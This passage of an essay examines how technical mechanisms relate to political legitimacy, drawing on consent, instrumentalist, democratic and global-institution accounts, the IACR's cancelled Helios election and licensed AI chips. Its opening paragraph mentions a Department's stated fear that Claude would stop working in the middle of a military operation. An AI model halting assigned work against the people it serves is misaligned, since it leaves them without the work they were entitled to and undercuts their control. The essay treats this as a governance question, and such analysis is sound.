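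One practical answer is to allow more people to stop a model than to restart it. Some factories let any worker halt the production line but require a supervisor to restart it, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than an accident. That rule would suit most office uses of AI, but it suits a military operation much less well, since the Department's stated fear was that Claude would stop working in the middle of one.

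## Can a mechanism supply any of the conditions of legitimacy?

The night-shift engineer's authority to stop a model comes from the company's owners, through the board. That authority must ultimately rest on something, and philosophers disagree about what. It might rest on the consent of those who must obey, the good that obedience does, or a procedure that gives everyone an equal say. Each view sets conditions for a right to rule, and engineering can help meet some of them.

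### Four accounts of the right to rule

The most demanding account requires consent. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) defends a version that goes back to John Locke, in which legitimacy is an exclusive right to impose duties on people, to have them comply, and to use force if they refuse. A state has this right over a person only if that person agreed freely and knew what the agreement involved, and only while the state keeps to the terms. An agreement to take part in something immoral binds nobody. Because legitimacy depends on each person's own dealings with the state, a state can be legitimate for one person and not for their neighbour.

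Simmons distinguishes whether a state has the right to rule from whether it is a good thing to have. An insurance company may be honest, efficient and cheap, but it has no right to sign people up without asking and then bill them. He argues that even a just and useful state likewise has no right to rule people who never agreed to join it. Almost nobody chose the state they live in, so very few states could pass this test, and Simmons accepts that result.

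The main rival view in Simmons's article is Immanuel Kant's. Kant held that people's rights are insecure until everyone lives under common laws, so each person has a duty to accept them. Simmons replies that one peaceful person who stays outside a secure society does its members little harm. That reply would not help a developer whose training run endangered other people, since Simmons thinks everyone has a duty not to harm others, whether or not they have joined a society. But a right to stop one dangerous run is much narrower than a right to license every chip.

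Joseph Raz gave consent a smaller role. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argued that people normally ought to accept an authority if following its directives, rather than their own judgement, makes them more likely to do what they already have reason to do. A patient who wants to recover, for example, does better to take the dose a pharmacist recommends than to guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such theories as instrumentalist. Raz later added that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself, which would presumably rule out an authority on whom to marry. On this account, a safety agency could have authority over an inexperienced laboratory but not over one that understood the risks better than the agency did, unless both laboratories needed to follow a common rule.

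Thomas Christiano's defence of democracy in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the fact that people disagree about what justice requires, and that everyone's judgement tends to favour their own interests and experience. Christiano argues that giving each person an equal say treats them all as equals in a way they can see for themselves. Someone who disobeys the result puts their own judgement above everyone else's. A majority loses its authority if it takes away a minority's votes or basic liberties, because it no longer treats the members of that minority as equals.

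There is no world electorate, so Christiano's account is hard to apply to a body that governs many countries. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). They do not think the consent of states is enough. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no authority to pass on, and a weak democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO when staying out would cost it so much. Their standard looks for:

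- the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights
- no persistent violation of the least controversial human rights
- benefits that no feasible alternative could greatly improve on
- conduct that matches the institution's stated goals and procedures
- reliable information, and openness to challenges from outsiders about its goals and about whom it answers to.

The better an institution does on rights, benefits and conduct, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. An institution that falls short on one of these may still be legitimate if the alternative is grim and the institution seems willing and able to improve. This account best fits the plans for several governments to approve the rules in AI chips.

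### Which conditions a mechanism could meet

| Account | What a mechanism could provide | What it could only give evidence for | What it cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (Simmons) | A ruler who keeps to the agreed terms | What the terms were, and which keys signed them | Whether people could have refused |
| Reasons people already have (Raz) | Prompt, uniform application of a directive | Whether people who follow the directive do better | Whether people should decide the matter for themselves |
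| Democracy (Christiano) | A correct count of the votes | Whether every vote had equal weight | Who should be able to vote |
| Global institutions (Buchanan and Keohane) | Conduct that matches a stated procedure | Benefits, and some violations of rights | Whether the institution answers to the right people |

The entries in the "provide" column hold only for the parts of a job that a machine carries out. Buchanan and Keohane describe how, in the 1990s, the International Monetary Fund attached conditions to its loans but relaxed enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A mechanism that automatically suspended payments whenever a borrower missed a published target would have made this favouritism much harder.

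The United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while it was under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. A tamper-proof ledger of the sales would have recorded the official price of every barrel but not these payments, because the companies made them outside the system.

The last entry in the table is easy to overlook, since people often ask for more accountability without saying to whom. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors. If engineers gave those donors a perfect record of every decision, the Bank would follow the donors' wishes more closely, but the people who live with its projects would be no better off.

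### One rule for everyone

Engineering can do most for legitimacy by letting people check that officials followed a rule they chose in advance. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) call this property "procedural regularity". It has four parts: the same rule decided every case, officials fixed the rule before they knew whose cases it would decide, anyone with the rule and the inputs would get the same result, and no interested party controlled any random choices.

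The tools are commitments (digital sealed envelopes) and zero-knowledge proofs. A visa lottery could use them as follows:

1. Before anyone applies, the department publishes a commitment to its selection program and to a secret random number.
2. It publishes a commitment to each application as it arrives.
3. After the deadline, officials roll dice in public, and the program combines the result with the secret number to make its random choices.
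4. The department gives each applicant a proof that the committed program, using those numbers, produced that applicant's result.

An official could no longer add a nephew after the deadline or change the rule after seeing who had applied. A rejected applicant could check this without seeing anyone else's file. The method also works when the rule has to stay secret, such as a tax office's rule for choosing whom to audit. The office can prove that it applied the same rule to everybody and show the rule itself only to a court or an oversight body.

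This contributes to legitimacy. On a consent account, people can hold a ruler to its terms only if they can tell when it breaks them. Christiano wants people to be able to see that they are being treated as equals, and a valid proof lets an applicant see part of that equal treatment. Without the proof, the applicant must take the word of the department that made the decision.

Committing to a rule doesn't guarantee that the rule is good. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its visa lottery because a programming error had drawn about 90% of the winners from the first two days of a month-long application period. The department could have committed to that faulty program in advance and applied it to everyone. To rule out the error, it would also have needed a test or a proof that the program gave every entry the same chance. Kroll and colleagues recommend designing programs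 so that people can prove such properties, but someone has to choose which properties to prove.

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim objects that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than from the code, so neither randomisation nor constraints set in advance can guarantee its absence. Suppose a bank commits to a rule that refuses loans to anyone who has moved house three times in five years. It can prove that it applied the rule to every customer, but the rule will still fall hardest on people whose landlords keep evicting them. Kim's objection shows that procedural regularity is not enough for fairness. Procedural regularity is still useful, because a customer who wants to challenge the rule is in a stronger position if the bank cannot pretend to have used a different one.

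### Why a ruler might want to be bound

Binding a ruler can also help the ruler, who may otherwise be unable to make a believable promise. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. Suppose a lender wants an average return of 5% and thinks there is a 10% chance that the king will repay nothing. The lender will charge interest at a rate *r* for which

0.9 × (1 + *r*) = 1.05,

which makes *r* about 16.7%. If something reduces the chance of default to 1%, the rate falls to about 6.1%. The king gains by giving up the power to default, even if he never meant to use it.

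Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied this idea to English history in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Charles II had stopped payments to his bankers in 1672, and Stuart kings had repeatedly forced people to lend. After the revolution of 1688, the crown needed Parliament's agreement to raise taxes, and it soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the late 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that lenders trusted a government that could not easily break its promises. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that rates stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars, so the new constitution probably took effect more slowly than North and Weingast suggested.

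A regulator may promise never to use chip licences to favour its own country's companies, but foreign buyers have reason to doubt it. The promise is easier to believe if the chips apply one public rule and cannot accept an order against a single owner. Buchanan and Keohane argue that global institutions are useful partly because they give states ways to show that their promises are credible.

Unlike a lock, Parliament had members with their own interests who could bargain with the crown, so it could approve new taxes when a war required them. A chip with a permanent rule enforces that rule even when circumstances change. Only a small minority of English people could vote, however, and keeping faith with its lenders gave the crown no better claim to rule everyone else. Even a tyrant can gain from credible commitment, because people fear a threat more when the tyrant cannot relent. Binding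 a ruler therefore adds to legitimacy only when the people under its rule have reason to want the terms.

### An election that gives losers evidence

A voting system should be judged by whether it gives the losers good evidence that they lost, since winners rarely ask for a recount. Designers of verifiable elections have worked for more than forty years on how to show that the result is correct and how to keep votes private (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, 2024).

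The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, has faced both questions in its own elections. When it used paper ballots, members had to trust the election officers for both correctness and anonymity, according to Joux's *Voting for IACR*. It later adopted Helios, an open-source online voting system. In autumn 2025 its members used it to elect three directors and four officers, and three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result.

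Helios relies on a way of adding up votes without opening them. Each trustee picks a secret number, *a*, *b* or *c*, and publishes g<sup>a</sup>, g<sup>b</sup> or g<sup>c</sup>. Here g is a fixed public number, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from g<sup>a</sup> to *a* with today's computers. Multiplying the three published values gives the election's public key, h = g<sup>a+b+c</sup>. For each candidate, the voter's computer encrypts a vote *v*, which is 1 or 0, with a fresh random number *r*:

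(g<sup>r</sup>, g<sup>v</sup>h<sup>r</sup>).

Anyone can then multiply all the encrypted votes for one candidate together. If *R* is the sum of the random numbers and *V* is the candidate's total, this gives

(g<sup>R</sup>, g<sup>V</sup>h<sup>R</sup>).

Finding *V* requires dividing by h<sup>R</sup>, which equals g<sup>Ra</sup> × g<sup>Rb</sup> × g<sup>Rc</sup>. Each trustee can compute one of these factors from g<sup>R</sup> and their own secret number. Anyone with all three factors can calculate g<sup>V</sup>, then find *V* by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until one fits. Without *c*, the factor g<sup>Rc</sup> is missing and the total stays hidden.

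Each voter's computer attaches a proof that the vote is 0 or 1, so nobody can cast 500 votes at once. The trustees prove that their factors are correct. Each voter can check that their own encrypted ballot is on the public list, and anyone can repeat the multiplication. A losing candidate therefore doesn't have to trust the trustees about the total. The checks don't show that everyone on the electoral roll belonged there, or that each voter was free from pressure.

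### The lost key

Voting ended on 16 November. On 21 November IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had "irretrievably lost their private key" and that nobody could complete the count. It called the loss an honest mistake. Members could see on the election's public page that two trustees had supplied their shares and one had not.

The cryptography worked as its designers intended. No two trustees together could read a member's vote, and even all three together could not have announced a false total without failing the public checks. These protections still held after the key was gone, which is why the association could not recover the result.

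Benaloh and colleagues had warned in June 2024, in a paper announced on the IACR's own website, that human trustees rarely have a clear understanding of their responsibilities. The association responded to the loss by letting two of three trustees decrypt future results and by adopting written procedures for handling keys, as reported in Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. The effect of the new threshold is easy to estimate. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their key and a 2% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others:

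| Trustees needed | Chance that lost keys prevent a count | Chance that corrupt trustees can read votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |

With these figures, the change makes a failed count about 50 times less likely and a breach of secrecy about 150 times more likely. Two corrupt trustees could now read votes or see partial results before voting closed, but they still could not falsify the total. The new threshold seems a better balance for a scholarly society, though voters under a violent government might reasonably prefer the old one. No formula can determine how many failed elections voters should accept to keep their ballots secret.

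### Who could order a new vote?

The loss of the key made a count impossible, but it didn't determine what the association should do next. The association could have held another vote on Helios or gone back to paper. IACR said it had "decided" to void the election and start again. The heise online news report *WTF* attributes the announcement to the election committee and the board. The new vote ran from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll. Terms of office run for whole calendar years, so this left eleven days before the new terms were due to start.

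The authority for this decision had to come from the association's bylaws. Under Article VI of IACR's *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025), a copy with proposed changes marked, the board appoints at least three of its own members as a committee to carry out the election. The article does not mention trustees, lost keys or voiding a vote, but a committee responsible for an election can reasonably claim the power to repeat one that produced no result. The bylaws also let the president fill a vacant post with the board's approval. Moti Yung, the trustee who had lost the key, resigned, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

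Two other provisions are harder to reconcile with the new election. The committee must send out ballots by 31 October, and no new election could have met that deadline because it had already passed. A "substantial change to the voting system" also needs the members' approval in advance, either at a meeting or in a referendum. It is debatable whether lowering the threshold was a substantial change. Helios, the ballot and the counting rule stayed the same, but two people acting together could now read a member's vote, where three had been needed before. The committee could have avoided the question by returning to paper ballots, which the bylaws allow at any time without approval.

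Members who objected would have had little time. In the bylaws that IACR put up for approval in October 2025, a tenth of the members can demand a referendum, but the votes can't be counted until six weeks after the ballots go out, and the new election would have been over by then. The board can get approval faster by asking the members present at the next general meeting to accept or reject its major decisions.

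By Simmons's standard, the rerun still had a stronger claim to legitimacy than most acts of government. People join the IACR and accept its bylaws by choice, and anyone who registers for its conferences can decline membership. The rerun took only the candidates' time. The authority to hold it came from the members' agreement and a sensible reading of the bylaws. Helios could show members that the first vote was unrecoverable, but it could not establish who had the power to call another.

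The old threshold also gave each trustee a power that is not in the bylaws. If the last trustee to act could see the other two shares, that trustee could work out the result in private and then decide whether to release the final share. A trustee who disliked the winners could claim to have lost the key. There is no sign that this happened in 2025, but the protocol provides no way to distinguish an honest loss from a refusal. Under the new threshold, a single trustee can no longer block a result.

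### Do designs hand out power by themselves?

The trustees' veto illustrates a more general challenge to the distinction between mechanism integrity and authority. If a design gives people power before anyone has discussed who should have it, engineers may be deciding questions of authority without noticing.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technical choices can work like legislation. One of his examples is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed with public money. It was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Nobody had plotted against small farmers, and the machine worked well. Winner also thought that some technologies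 more or less require a certain kind of rule, as an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. An AI chip that stops working unless it receives a new licence every three months similarly requires someone to issue licences, so its designers have created a powerful office before anyone has been appointed to it.

The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway made a similar case to his profession in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), where he wrote that "cryptography rearranges power". He discusses identity-based encryption, in which a person's email address can serve as their public key. This is convenient, but a central authority generates everyone's private keys and can therefore read everyone's messages. A security proof for the system may still be correct, because it assumes that the authority is honest.

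Rogaway's example shows a weakness in relying on mechanism integrity, which holds only under stated assumptions. Someone has to decide who counts as a possible attacker under those assumptions. If the specification for a licensed chip lists smugglers and thieves as possible attackers but not the regulator, a chip that lets the regulator spy on its owner can pass every test. The choice of assumptions looks technical, but it can determine whose abuses the tests cover.

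Winner and Rogaway are right that designs are not neutral, so questions about authority should come up while engineers are still writing the specification. But their criticisms also depend on separating those questions from questions about how well a design works. Winner objected to the tomato harvester because a public university had helped to reorganise an industry without asking the people it would put out of work, and data on how many tomatoes the machine picked would not have answered that objection.

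### When a failed mechanism weakens authority

Accounts that judge authority by its results raise a different challenge. On Raz's view, a safety agency has authority over a laboratory only if its directives help the laboratory act on good reasons, such as not endangering the public. If smugglers can easily defeat the agency's chips, honest laboratories may give up useful work while reckless ones carry on, and the directives may protect nobody. Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution unable to perform the functions that justify it has a weaker claim to rule. An engineer's discovery that a dip in voltage defeats the chip's signature check therefore matters to the government asking who gave the three licensing bodies their authority.

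A failed mechanism can also undermine the conditions that the other accounts set for legitimacy. If data centres agreed to report only their total computing, but the firmware secretly reports which models they run, the licensing bodies have gone beyond what the data centres consented to. If a voting system miscounts, the declared winners lack the authority that Christiano's equal vote would have given them.

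Legitimacy also affects how reliable a mechanism is, because much of that reliability depends on cooperation. For example, manufacturers must refuse to weaken their firmware, owners must admit inspectors, and researchers must report flaws rather than sell them. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution may be unable to do its job unless people regard its rules as binding. Their argument is about acceptance rather than legitimacy, but people with good grounds to think a ruler has no right to rule are more likely to help others get round the controls.

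A working mechanism is still not sufficient for legitimacy. Suppose thieves copy two of the three licensing keys and, to avoid attention, issue exactly the licences that the real bodies would have issued. Every chip behaves as before, and the public is just as safe. Simmons and Christiano would both say that the thieves have no authority, Simmons because nobody agreed to their rule and Christiano because nobody had a vote on it.

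Raz's account has more difficulty with the thieves, because for now people do as well by following the thieves' licences as by following the real ones. A defender of Raz can reply that people must be able to rely on an authority, and that the thieves might change the terms tomorrow. That is a good reply, but it depends on the thieves' motives and on whether anyone can remove the thieves, and no test of the chip would reveal either.

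So the two questions remain distinct, although the answer to one is often evidence about the other. On all four accounts, a mechanism that fails can weaken or destroy a claim to rule, but a mechanism that works does not establish one. A regulator whose chips pass every test has met a condition that some rightful rulers fail to meet, but it still has to show why it should have authority over the data centres.
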